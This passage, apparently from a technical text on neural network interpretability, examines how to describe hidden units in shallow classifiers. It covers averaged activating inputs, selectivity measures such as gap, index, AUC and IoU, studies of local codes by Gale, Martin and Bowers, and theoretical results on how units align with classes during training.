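But the patterns in a small band can share properties by chance. Fourteen on-or-off inputs form 91 pairs. In five random patterns, each pair has a 1 in 16 chance of always agreeing or always differing, so about six pairs would do so by chance. With 20 random patterns, even one such pair is very unlikely. The number of patterns in a band therefore matters as much as how neatly they can be described.

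### Averaging the inputs that turn a unit on

Another way to get a picture of a unit is to average all the images that activate it and subtract the average of all the images that don't. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, did this with MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network isn't shallow, since it has 64 ReLU units in one hidden layer and 16 in a second. Averaging is especially useful for the second layer, because the incoming weights there come from other hidden units and don't form an image.

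An average can include pixels that the unit ignores. The unit q = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) from the four-pixel example ignores pixels 3 and 4. Here is what the method gives for q on all sixteen possible images, and then on the eight images in which pixel 3 is a copy of pixel 2:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of averages, all sixteen images | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
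| Difference of averages, pixel 3 copies pixel 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the second set of images, pixel 3 seems to matter as much as the other two, although changing it would have no effect on the unit. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so averages usually look smoother and more like recognisable shapes than the weights do. Both pictures are correct, but the weights show which changes to the input would change the activation, while the averages show what tends to be in the image when the unit is active.

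For a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer, the average of the images that activate it will also activate it, because the average's weighted sum is the average of their weighted sums. This isn't guaranteed in a second layer, or for value units. The value unit that detects "same" is fully active for (0,0) and (1,1) and nearly inactive for (0,1) and (1,0). Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so subtracting one average from the other gives a blank picture, even though the unit separates the two cases perfectly.

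Yerrapati and colleagues then examined the weights from the last hidden layer to the ten digits and found that no digit depended on a single unit. Digit 3, for example, had a strong positive weight from unit 3 and a negative one from unit 8. This describes the weights correctly, but some of their interpretations go beyond what the weights show. They infer from the positive weights of units 6 and 8 to digit 0 that these units' features are more common in images of 0, but the thick-pen example showed that this doesn't follow. They also treat a negative weight by itself as evidence against a digit, which it isn't necessarily.

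### Searching for the most exciting input

With a deep network, researchers often start from a random image and change it step by step in whatever direction increases a unit's activation. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, activation maximisation, in 2009. A shallow network doesn't need this search, because the direction that increases the weighted sum is w for every image. If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the image that maximises the sum has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative.

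That image usually doesn't resemble anything in the data. Only about a fifth of the pixels in an MNIST digit contain any ink, but a unit may have positive weights on half of them. The synthetic image then has far more ink than any digit, and we can learn little from it about which digits activate the unit or how strongly.

A common alternative is to look at the real images that activate the unit most. These are inputs the network might actually receive, but they show only the top of the unit's activation range. Suppose a unit responds to a horizontal stroke near the top of the image, and sevens have the longest such strokes. The ten images that activate it most could all be sevens even if most fives activate it half as strongly. Anyone who saw only those ten would call it a "seven" unit and miss its contributions to the logits when the input is a five.

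### What a unit responds to and what it is used for

In 1988, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski published the best-known warning about inferring a unit's function from its inputs. Their network estimated the curvature of a surface from a shaded image, a problem known as "shape from shading", and was not a classifier. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes the experiment and its implications for brain research.

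The network learned from images of simple curved surfaces lit from various directions. Its input units were modeled on cells that relay signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Some of these cells respond to a light spot on a dark surround, and others to the reverse. A single hidden layer connected the input units to output units that jointly represented how strongly the surface curved and in which direction it curved most.

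After training, many hidden units responded best to bars or edges at a particular angle. They helped the network work out the curvature of the surface between an object's boundaries, though its task did not require finding the boundaries themselves. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that cells with similar responses, the "simple cells" that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, detect such boundaries.

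The output units provide even better evidence, because the training targets fixed their function in advance. Lehky and Sejnowski tested these units with bars of light, as a physiologist would test a cell. The units behaved like another known type of cortical cell, which stops responding when a bar is too long. Someone who knew only this result would probably have concluded that the units detected short bars or line ends, but they represented curvature.

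Lehky and Sejnowski proposed that one must also examine a unit's "projective field", meaning its outgoing connections and the units they affect. Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that one can't determine a unit's function from its receptive field alone. The experiment supports this conclusion well. It shows that "responds to bars at 45 degrees" is an incomplete description of a hidden unit, though not a false one. In a shallow classifier, the rest of the description is easy to obtain, because the projective field is just the list of outgoing weights.

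Studying the units of only one trained network can also mislead, as Churchland and Sejnowski report. NETtalk, the pronunciation network, had 80 hidden units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with /k/, the researchers computed every hidden unit's average activation. Typically, about 15 units had high average activation for a pairing and the others were nearly silent. When the researchers trained NETtalk again from different random weights, it performed about as well, but the individual units responded very differently. The relations between the pairings were more stable, and in every network the patterns for vowels formed one group and those for consonants another. A description of one unit may therefore be accurate for that network but of little use in explaining how networks in general solve the task.

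### Measures of selectivity

Researchers who want to compare hundreds of units need a number instead of a picture. A selectivity measure expresses how differently a unit responds to one class and to all the others. The strictest common measure is the gap between the ranges of activation:

gap = (lowest activation for the class) − (highest activation for any other input)

If the gap is positive, the unit is a local code for that class on the tested inputs; if it is negative, the ranges overlap. For a unit that is silent for one class and active for the rest, the two ranges swap roles.

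The selectivity index uses averages. Let m be the unit's highest average activation for any class, and r its average activation for all the other classes. Then

index = (m − r) / (m + r)

For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit outputs 0 for every class but one. Ari Morcos and colleagues borrowed the idea from neuroscience and applied it to deep image classifiers in 2018.

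These two measures can rank units in opposite orders, as in this example:

| | Activations for the class | Activations for other classes | Index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.85 to 0.95, average 0.9 | 0 to 0.95, average 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| Unit B | 0.52 to 0.58, average 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.48, average 0.45 | 0.1 | +0.04 |

Unit A has the higher index, but some inputs from other classes activate it as strongly as any member of its preferred class does. Unit B's activation barely varies, yet a cut-off at 0.5 separates its preferred class perfectly from the others. A large outgoing weight can amplify this small difference, so it can still affect the output.

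The index is also low for a unit that indicates a class by being inactive. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 for every digit except 7, and 0 for every 7. If the ten digits are equally common, m is 0.9, r is 0.8 and the index is only 0.06, even though the unit's activation perfectly separates 7s from the other digits.

The gap has the opposite weakness, because it depends on just two inputs. One mislabelled image or one odd piece of handwriting can make it negative, and adding more test inputs can only reduce it.

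A measure between the two is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input from outside it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. But a unit can have a high AUC even when the inputs that activate it most are outside the class. Suppose 1,000 images include 100 sevens. If nine of the other images activate the unit more than any seven does, and the remaining 891 activate it less than every seven does, the AUC is still 0.99.

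Even a positive gap can be weak evidence if there are few test inputs. A cut-off on a sigmoid unit's activation is equivalent to a cut-off on its weighted sum, and a weighted sum of many inputs can fit almost any labels on a small data set. In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula that gives the chance of a perfect fit to random labels. If one labelled the 104 sonar training echoes by tossing a coin, the chance that some weighted sum of the 60 inputs, with a suitable cut-off, separated the two labels perfectly would be 96%. For all 208 echoes, it would be less than one in a hundred million.

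In 1998 Juan Manuel Torres-Moreno and Mirta Gordon found that a single weighted sum separates all 208 real echoes by kind of target. This is good evidence that the two kinds really differ, whereas perfect separation of the 104 training echoes alone would have been very weak evidence. Gorman and Sejnowski's training procedure did not find such a sum, and their network without hidden units classified only 79.3% of its training echoes correctly.

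### Testing an explanation

Selectivity measures are based on a list of classes, so they cannot test a description such as "a horizontal stroke near the top" if no class matches it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a good description as one that lets a person predict which inputs will activate the unit strongly. They score a description by comparing the unit's activation on each input with whether the described concept is present in that input.

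Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into this scheme and found that many of them check only part of the prediction. The most common method is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This measures what they call recall, the fraction of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. It doesn't measure precision, the fraction of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit, so it misses inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit.

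In one example, a unit is active for two dogs and a cat and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct explanation is "pet". But "animal" also has perfect recall, since all three activating images show animals, and "dog" has perfect precision, since both dogs activate the unit. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the unit by the number that do at least one. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

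Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to inputs that lack the concept, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a clearly lower score in both tests.

The selectivity index does badly by this standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are sevens, and a unit's activation is 1 for every seven and 0 for every other image. The table compares the correct explanation with one that covers only half of the sevens and one that covers all the sevens plus 100 other images. The index is calculated by treating the images each explanation describes as the preferred class.

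| Measure | All sevens | Half of the sevens | Sevens and 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference between average activations | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The index hardly falls when the explanation is too narrow, because the 50 unlabelled sevens barely change the average of 950 images. It doesn't fall at all when the explanation is too broad, because the remaining images still average zero. So a high index doesn't show whether a unit responds to sevens, only to sevens with a crossbar, or to some wider group of images that includes the sevens.

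Oikarinen and colleagues ran their checks on units in vision and language models. Five of the 18 measures passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, AUC and the difference between average activations failed. Scoring an explanation on a mix of random inputs and the inputs that activate the unit most strongly also failed, because such a sample contains far too many strong activations.

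They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and IoU shows why. Unlike correlation, IoU requires choosing a cut-off above which an activation counts as "active". If only the top 1% of the 1,000 images count, at most 10 of the 100 sevens can qualify, so even a unit with a perfect gap for sevens gets an IoU of at most 0.1. A ReLU unit has a natural cut-off at zero, but a sigmoid unit doesn't.

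These checks would be easy to apply to the older studies. One could describe a sonar unit as "wide bandwidth", have someone label new echoes without seeing the unit's activations, and correlate the labels with the activations. The echoes should be new because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, testing an explanation on the data that suggested it favours explanations that happened to fit those data. Yerrapati and colleagues interpret their MNIST units by looking at the averaged images and do not measure how well the interpretations predict activations.

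A high score would still show only how well an explanation describes the unit's response to inputs, which is all that Oikarinen and colleagues set out to evaluate. In the shape-from-shading network, the explanation "a bar at 45 degrees" could predict a hidden unit's activations almost perfectly without indicating that the network uses the unit to estimate curvature.

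## When does a single unit stand for a whole class?

Some trained networks contain units that separate one class from all the others. A classifier does not need these local codes, since a binary code over four hidden units is enough to tell ten classes apart. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), Gale, Martin and Bowers made the first systematic count of such units, in well over a thousand networks with one hidden layer. They generated their own data so they could vary what the members of a class had in common and see how the number of local codes changed.

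### Ten classes of random bits

Each input was a string of 500 bits, made up of ten blocks of 50. Each class had its own block, which was all ones in every member of that class. The other 450 bits were random, and in the standard data a third of them were ones. There were 50 examples of each class.

Here is a miniature version with 12 bits, three classes and two examples of each class:

| Class | Bits 1–4 | Bits 5–8 | Bits 9–12 | Ones in bits 1–4 |
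|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 0100 | 0010 | 4 |
| A | 1111 | 1000 | 0001 | 4 |
| B | 0100 | 1111 | 1000 | 1 |
| B | 0011 | 1111 | 0000 | 2 |
| C | 1000 | 0010 | 1111 | 1 |
| C | 0001 | 0100 | 1111 | 1 |

The unit relu(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3), which detected a bright row in the four-pixel example, outputs 1 for both A inputs and 0 for the other four, so it is a local code for A. This kind of unit works even better on the full-sized data, because every member of a class has 50 ones in that class's block, while an input from another class has about 17 there and rarely 30 or more.

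The networks had 500 inputs, a hidden layer of varying size and, in the standard version, 50 outputs. The correct output for each class was a pattern of 25 ones and 25 zeros, so each output unit had to be on for about half of the classes. Most networks had sigmoid hidden units and some had ReLUs. After 45,000 training passes through the examples, every network classified all of them correctly. Each point in the results is an average over at least ten networks.

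### Counting the local codes

Gale and colleagues counted a unit as a local code if the gap between its activations for one class and for all other inputs was above 0.05. They print this formula for the gap:

min[min(A) − max(not A), max(A) − min(not A)]

Here min(A) is the unit's lowest activation for any member of class A, and max(not A) is its highest activation for any other input. The formula is correct for a unit that switches on for a class but not for one that switches off. For example, if a unit's activation lies between 0.1 and 0.2 for As and between 0.4 and 0.9 for everything else, a cut-off at 0.3 separates the two groups. The gap between them is 0.2, but the formula gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. It gives the same value for a unit that cannot separate the groups because its activations range from 0.1 to 0.9 in both. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis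 by one of the three authors, calculates the gap for switching on, min(A) − max(not A), separately from the gap for switching off, min(not A) − max(A). The 2018 paper shows a unit that switches off and gives its value as about −0.2, which looks like the second gap with its sign reversed, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the counts.

A threshold of 0.05 is low, although Gale and colleagues say that most of the units they counted were above it. Martin points out that Bowers's group has required gaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in different studies, which makes their counts hard to compare. For ReLUs the threshold has no fixed meaning, because rescaling a unit's weights can change the gap without changing the network's output. Gale and colleagues found slightly more local codes with ReLUs than with sigmoids and suggested this was because ReLUs train faster, but the scale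 of the activations could also explain the difference.

They also calculated that if a unit's activations were in random order, the chance of all 50 members of a class having the highest activations would be less than one in 10^69. This is the wrong comparison for the same reason as with the 104 sonar training echoes. When there are as many input bits as examples, some weighted sum can separate almost any 50 examples from the other 450. A good test would be to generate new examples of each class and check whether the gap remains.

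### The shared block as a short cut

Local codes usually made up 0 to 10% of the hidden layer. With the standard data, their number was highest in networks with about 1,000 hidden units, and their share of the layer was highest at about 500. The peak is broad. Curves that Gale and colleagues fitted to a later experiment start at 20.6 local codes for 500 units and 19.7 for 1,000, or about 4% and 2% of the layer. The researchers suggest that local codes use a limited number of units efficiently, and that they are unnecessary in a very large layer because it has so much spare capacity.

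The network also formed more local codes when it had fewer examples of each class to learn. It formed many more when only a ninth of the random bits, rather than a third, were ones. In these sparser data, two members of the same class differ in about 89 bits on average, and two members of different classes in about 168. In the standard data, the averages are 200 and 244, and some pairs from the same class differ more than some pairs from different classes.

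Gale and colleagues explain both results by saying that the shared block gives the network a short cut. Instead of learning 50 separate examples, it can learn to detect one block. To test this, they switched off a random part of the block in every example. In networks with 500 hidden units, the fitted number of local codes was

20.6 − 30.7√P

where P is the fraction of the block that was switched off. Corrupting a tenth of the block cuts the number from about 21 to 11, and when P reaches about 0.4 there are none left. This is the best evidence in the study that the units respond to the shared block and have not just memorised the training examples.

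The shortcut still exists at that point, however. If exactly 20 of the 50 bits are off in each member of a class, every member still has 30 ones in its block, compared with about 17 for other inputs. By the binomial formula, the chance that none of the other 450 examples reaches 30 is about 96%. A unit that counted the ones in the block could therefore usually still separate the class perfectly, but training no longer produced such units. So to produce a local code, a feature has to stand out clearly from the rest of the input as well as identify a class.

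The experimenters built the short cut into the data by giving each class its own block, with no overlap between blocks. Few natural classes have a feature that is present in every member and mostly absent elsewhere. Martin tested a milder version by generating classes that varied in how similar their members were to one another, without giving them a fixed block. He trained 1,080 networks with one hidden layer on these data and scored each unit at the single cut-off that best separated its preferred class from other inputs. The score is the fraction of the class above the cut-off minus the fraction of other inputs above it, so a perfect local code scores 1.

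The average selectivity score was 0.81 when members of a class were very similar to each other and different from everything else. It was between 0.58 and 0.65 when they were no more similar to each other than to members of other classes. In a second experiment, the classes within each data set varied in how similar their members were to each other and to other classes. The difference between these two similarities predicted almost perfectly which classes had the most selective units (a rank correlation of 0.99). So the principle doesn't depend on the artificial blocks. However, these averages are for selectivity in general, and most of the units were not local codes.

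Plaut and McClelland predicted that when similar inputs call for unrelated outputs, training should produce something close to one unit per item. These results don't necessarily contradict that, because the prediction was about single items, such as one person's face. A unit that responds to only one item in a class of 50 is highly selective for the item but a poor detector of the class. Martin's second experiment fits the prediction, because units that preferred the least coherent class were active for less than a quarter of all inputs, and those that preferred the most coherent classes were active for more than 80%. His first experiment does not fit it, because units were active for slightly more of the inputs when the classes were incoherent (87 to 89%) than when they were most coherent (83%).

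### One output unit per class

Most classifiers have a one-hot output code, in which each class has its own output unit. Gale and colleagues avoided this in their standard networks because they thought that local codes at the output might induce local codes in the hidden layer. But when they tried one-hot outputs, very few local codes appeared there. They suggested that a network benefits from a few local codes somewhere, and that a one-hot output already supplies them. They therefore expected local codes to be very unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier.

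This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the output units come after the hidden layer and can't replace any of its computation. Another possible reason is that a detector for class A is more useful when the outputs are 50-bit patterns, because it can help set all 50 output units to their values for A. With a one-hot code it mainly helps one output unit, since the other nine are off for most inputs anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also changed the number of outputs along with the code, since the one-hot networks had 10 outputs and the others had 50.

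None of the networks in the study used a softmax. Each output unit had to be above 0.9 or below 0.1 on its own, whereas in a softmax classifier only the differences between logits matter. This limits how far the results apply to ordinary classifiers, which normally combine a softmax with one-hot targets.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, usually to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Gale and colleagues trained between 220 and 310 networks at each of five dropout rates. The last column of the table gives the chance that dropout switches off all of a class's local codes at once, assuming the average number of local codes is split equally among the ten classes. This column is not from their paper.

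| Dropout rate | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Chance that all of a class's local codes are off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8 | 34 | 0% |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4 | 29 | 7% |
| 50% | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7 | 41 | 24% |
| 70% | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15 | 57 | 29% |
| 90% | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0 | 125 | 46% |

More dropout produces more local codes only at high rates, though the paper's summary leaves out this condition. As dropout increases, the average number of local codes first falls from 18.4 to 16.1. This fall is almost six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. At 50% dropout the average is only slightly above its starting value, and engineers rarely use higher rates. At 90% it is four times as high as without dropout, but the networks vary widely and at least one had no local codes.

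Gale and colleagues argue that local codes protect a network against noise. They say that with 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses about 20% of its information every time, while a code with a single local unit keeps all its information 80% of the time and loses all of it the other 20%. Several local units for the same class would protect the network further.

The average loss is 20% in both cases, but the codes differ in how often that loss causes a mistake. Suppose a distributed code has ten units that each give equal evidence for a class, and the network recognises the class as long as at least six of them are active. With 20% dropout it fails only 3% of the time, while a network that relies on a single local unit fails 20% of the time. Three copies of the local unit reduce this to 0.8%, so duplicated local codes resist noise well at this rate. However, 20% is also the rate at which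 the number of local codes fell.

At 90% dropout, duplication is much less effective. The average network had about seven local codes for each class, and the chance that all of them are off at once is 46%. If some classes have more local codes than others, the average risk is even higher. Local codes alone therefore could not have kept these networks accurate during training. Many weakly informative units can do better. If 50 units remain active, each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right more than 99% of the time. Real units make correlated errors, so this figure is optimistic, but it shows that resistance to noise is not unique to local codes.

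Another explanation better fits the rise in local codes at high dropout rates. Geoffrey Hinton's group designed dropout to stop units from depending on particular partners. At a rate of 90%, any given partner is absent nine times out of ten, so a unit that helps only in combination with another is nearly useless. A unit that detects a class's shared block is still useful whichever other units are active. This explanation doesn't assume that the network relies on local codes, but it doesn't account for the dip at 20%.

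Gale and colleagues showed that some units carry enough information to identify a class. They did not remove those units and measure the effect, so they could not tell how much the networks' outputs depended on these local codes.

### Holding several items at once

Bowers had earlier proposed a different reason for networks to develop local codes. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), he and three colleagues argued that local codes make it possible to represent several things at once. Suppose four words have the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101 over the same four units. Activating the first two words together produces 1111, but so does activating the last two, so the units' activity doesn't show which pair is present. This problem, known as the superposition catastrophe, does not arise if each word has its own unit. In an example from the University of Bristol's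 announcement of the study, separate units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY can all be active without ambiguity.

The 2014 study trained a recurrent network, whose hidden units also receive their own previous activations as input, so that the network can store a list of words as it arrives. The network learned local codes for words and letters, and learned more of them when it had to hold more words at once. According to Martin, the units responded to whole words when the vocabulary was small and to single letters when it was larger. One unit had a gap of 0.9 for the made-up word "gus".

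In a follow-up study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues challenged the idea that networks need distributed codes to generalise. They trained a recurrent network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine three-part words. After training on only 30 words, the network could repeat lists of those words but almost never lists of new ones. After training on 300 words, it repeated new words very well, and Bowers and colleagues found local codes in this case. These codes were for letters, so the network could reuse them in words it had never seen. A code can thus be both local for letters and distributed for words, like the eight-unit code for coloured shapes.

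Martin could not reproduce the 2014 result. He trained several kinds of recurrent network on lists of different lengths and found no unit with a gap above 0.5, the original criterion. The most selective unit for a word had a gap of 0.47, and selectivity did not increase with the length of the list. His networks did not exactly match the originals, so the earlier result may depend on details of the training. But his networks could recall lists without highly selective units, so such units are not necessary to avoid the superposition catastrophe.

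An ordinary shallow classifier receives one input at a time and gives one answer, so it never has to hold two items at once. The local codes that Gale and colleagues found must have another cause, and the shared block is the more likely one.

### Faces, flowers and digits

The closest match to the 2018 result on real data is a 2017 study of faces by Ivan Vankov and Bowers, which Martin describes. They trained networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units on 400 photographs, ten of each of 40 people. The correct outputs were random patterns of ones and zeros, as in the standard networks of the 2018 study. When all ten photographs of a person had the same output pattern, one network of 500 hidden units had 16 with a gap above 0.3, including nine above 0.5. When every photograph had its own output pattern, no unit had a gap above 0.3.

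These gaps are much larger than the 0.05 that Gale and colleagues required, and nobody had added a shared block to the photographs. However, four of the 16 units were selective for the same person, and all 16 together covered only ten of the 40 people, so the network falls well short of Page's definition of a localist model. The 2018 networks may also fall short. Gale and colleagues report only totals, not the number for each class, but if 18 local codes were distributed at random among ten classes, one or two classes would typically have none.

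A network can classify perfectly without a selective unit for every class. One network in Martin's second experiment on artificial data had ten hidden ReLUs, one of which was never active. Three of the other nine were local codes, for classes 0, 8 and 9, with gaps between 0.06 and 0.15. None of the nine had class 2, 4, 5 or 7 as its preferred class, but the network classified every example of those classes correctly. It must have recognised them from combinations of units that responded more strongly to other classes.

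Martin also counted units in 78 softmax classifiers with one-hot targets and either one or four hidden layers. He used three standard data sets: Iris (four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species), MNIST (digits), and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). He counted only units that switch on for a class.

| Data | Hidden units | Units with a gap above 0 | Units with a gap above 0.5 |
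|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4,194 | 2,800 (67%) | 99 (2%) |
| MNIST | 3,529 | 6 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,824 | 6 (0.3%) | 0 |

The Iris result shows that one-hot outputs do not prevent local codes, at least on a very easy task. One of the three species has shorter petals than any flower of the other two, so petal length alone separates it from them, and a hidden unit can do the same by copying that input. The digits and clothes are closer to the problems that people use classifiers for, and local codes were very rare there. Martin left out all the inputs that a network misclassified, which should have made local codes easier to find.

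The contrast with the 2018 study is partly due to the number of inputs, since it is much easier for a unit to separate 500 strings of bits than thousands of handwritten digits. One exception in the sample was a sigmoid unit, in a network trained on clothes, whose activation was 0 for every correctly classified picture of trousers and 1 for every other picture. Its gap for switching off was therefore 1, the largest possible.

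Finally, Martin added a shortcut to MNIST by adding four pixels to each digit, in a position that differed between classes but was the same within each class. He then trained networks with four hidden layers. The extra pixels made units more selective for the classes that had them, but only 12 of the 30,231 units he counted in the experiments with altered digits separated a class perfectly. Four pixels are a small part of a 784-pixel image, whereas the shared block in the 2018 data was a tenth of the input and contained a quarter of its ones. Gale and colleagues also trained for 45,000 passes, compared with at most 5,000 in Martin's experiments, and found that gaps widen as training continues.

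## Can theory predict what the units will become?

For some kinds of data, researchers have proved what every hidden unit will respond to after training. In these cases, each working unit comes to respond to one whole class and nothing else. This happens even though the outputs are one-hot, and Gale and colleagues found very few local codes in networks with one-hot outputs. The proofs depend on strong assumptions about the inputs and the initial weights, and under other assumptions the units turn out differently.

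### Orthogonally separable data

The inner product x·x′ of two inputs is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) calls a two-class data set orthogonally separable if the inner product is positive for any two inputs of the same class and zero or negative for any two inputs of different classes. (Later papers require it to be strictly negative.) Orthogonal separability is a much stronger condition than linear separability, which only requires that some weighted sum separates the classes. In an orthogonally separable data set, the numbers in any single training input can serve as the weights.

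The following five inputs in the plane meet the condition. The last two columns show two units that will matter later.

| Input (x1, x2) | Class | relu(x1 + x2) | relu(−x1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | positive | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | positive | 3 | 0 |
| (6, 1) | positive | 7 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | negative | 0 | 3 |
| (−3, −1) | negative | 0 | 3 |

The positive inputs lie to the upper right of the origin and the negative inputs to the left. Inputs of the same class are at most 54 degrees apart, and inputs of different classes are at least 98 degrees apart.

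Raw images never meet the strict condition, because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. Researchers therefore subtract the average image from every image first.

### The early phase: each unit picks a side

Suppose the network has ReLU units, no biases and a single output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Each unit j then has one outgoing weight, v_j. Suppose also that all the weights start very close to zero and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as gradient flow.

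While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, so the network gives each class a probability of about 0.5 and makes an equally large error on every input. The correction to the incoming weights w_j is then proportional to

v_j Σ_i y_i x_i

where y_i is +1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one, and the sum covers only the inputs that activate the unit. A unit with a positive outgoing weight therefore turns towards the positive inputs that activate it and away from the negative ones. The other units do not appear in the formula, so each unit develops as if it were alone. Because v_j is itself tiny, the weights stay small for a long time, but their direction can change completely.

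For example, a unit with a positive outgoing weight that starts in the direction (−1, 1) is at first active for (1, 2) and both negative inputs. The sum is then (1, 2) − (−3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (7, 2), so the unit turns clockwise towards (7, 2). On the way it becomes active for (2, 1), then inactive for (−3, −1), then active for (6, 1) and finally inactive for (−3, 1). It is now active for only the three positive inputs, and it keeps turning towards their sum, (9, 4).

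Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, proved that these changes go only one way. A unit with a positive outgoing weight stays active for any positive input that activates it, and never becomes active again for a negative input that has stopped activating it. This is because orthogonal separability makes every term in the sum push in the same direction when an input is about to switch the unit on or off. With n inputs, the set of inputs that activate a unit can therefore change at most n times. These changes take a time at most of the order of ln(n)/√μ, where μ measures how far the closest pair of inputs is from violating orthogonal separability. Units with negative outgoing weights behave the same way with the classes exchanged.

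Some units end up with neither class. If the only inputs were (2, 1) and (−3, 1), a unit pointing in the direction (0, −1) would output zero for both, so training would never change it. Such "dead" units are harmless as long as each class has at least one live unit. If m units start in random directions with positive outgoing weights, the chance that at least one ends up with the positive class is at least 1 − 2^(−m), or 99.9% for ten units.

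All units must align with one class or the other before the outputs grow away from zero, so the initial weights must be small. The proof requires a scale of about exp(−n ln(n)/√μ), divided by the square root of the number of units. For n = 100 inputs and μ = 0.25, ignoring constants, that is around 10^(−400), which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. In an experiment with handwritten digits, however, Min, Mallada and Vidal used a much larger initial scale of 10^(−6), and the units still aligned with the classes.

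### The late phase: the maximum-margin direction

After the early phase, each live unit is active for every input of one class and outputs zero for every input of the other. The ReLU has no effect on inputs from the unit's own class, because it leaves positive totals unchanged. So the network behaves like two linear networks, one trained only on the positive class and the other only on the negative class.

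The weights now grow without limit because larger weights always reduce the error further, but the direction of each unit's weights approaches the maximum-margin direction of its class. For class k, this is the vector u_k of norm 1 that maximizes the smallest value of u_k·x over the inputs x in that class.

In the example, the direction (9, 4), scaled to length 1, gives the positive inputs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (6, 1) the values 2.23, 1.73 and 5.89. The remaining error on an input shrinks exponentially as the network's output on it grows. If the outputs are five times these values, the error on (1, 2) is about a billion times the error on (6, 1), so the corrections come almost entirely from the inputs with the smallest outputs. The unit turns towards (1, 2) until (1, 2) and (2, 1) have equal values. This happens in the direction (1, 1), where the three values are 2.12, 2.12 and 4.95. Apart from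 its scale, this is the unit relu(x1 + x2) in the table. The maximum-margin direction of the negative class is (−1, 0), which gives relu(−x1).

Phuong and Lampert proved that, with two classes, all the live units end up pointing in one of two directions, so two units could in principle replace a network of any width. They also trained a network of 100 units by ordinary gradient descent on 500 artificial inputs of 20 numbers each, with the initial weights multiplied by 0.05. The units gathered around two directions, as predicted, and for most of them the cosine of the angle to the predicted direction was above 0.9.

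Min, Mallada and Vidal point out a gap in this proof. For the early phase, Phuong and Lampert relied on an older analysis in which the initial weights shrink towards zero, so their result doesn't show how small the initial weights have to be. The 2024 bounds fill this gap.

### More than two classes

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) extends the result to a softmax classifier with K classes and one-hot targets. Each unit now has K outgoing weights, and their direction also changes. If a unit's outgoing weight to class k is slightly larger than its others, its incoming weights turn towards the inputs of class k. The unit's activity on those inputs then increases its outgoing weight to class k, so the two changes reinforce each other.

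To state the theorem, let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden units' activations for input x, after dividing every weight in the network by the overall size of the weights. In the limit of long training, each class k has a list φ̄_k of length 1, with one entry per unit, such that

φ(x) = s_k (u_k·x) φ̄_k for every training input x of class k

φ̄_k ≥ 0, and φ̄_k·φ̄_l = 0 for any two different classes k and l

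Here s_k is a positive constant and u_k is again the maximum-margin direction of the class. The first line means that all inputs in a class produce the same activation pattern, differing only in its overall strength. The second means that the patterns have no negative entries and that those of different classes are at right angles.

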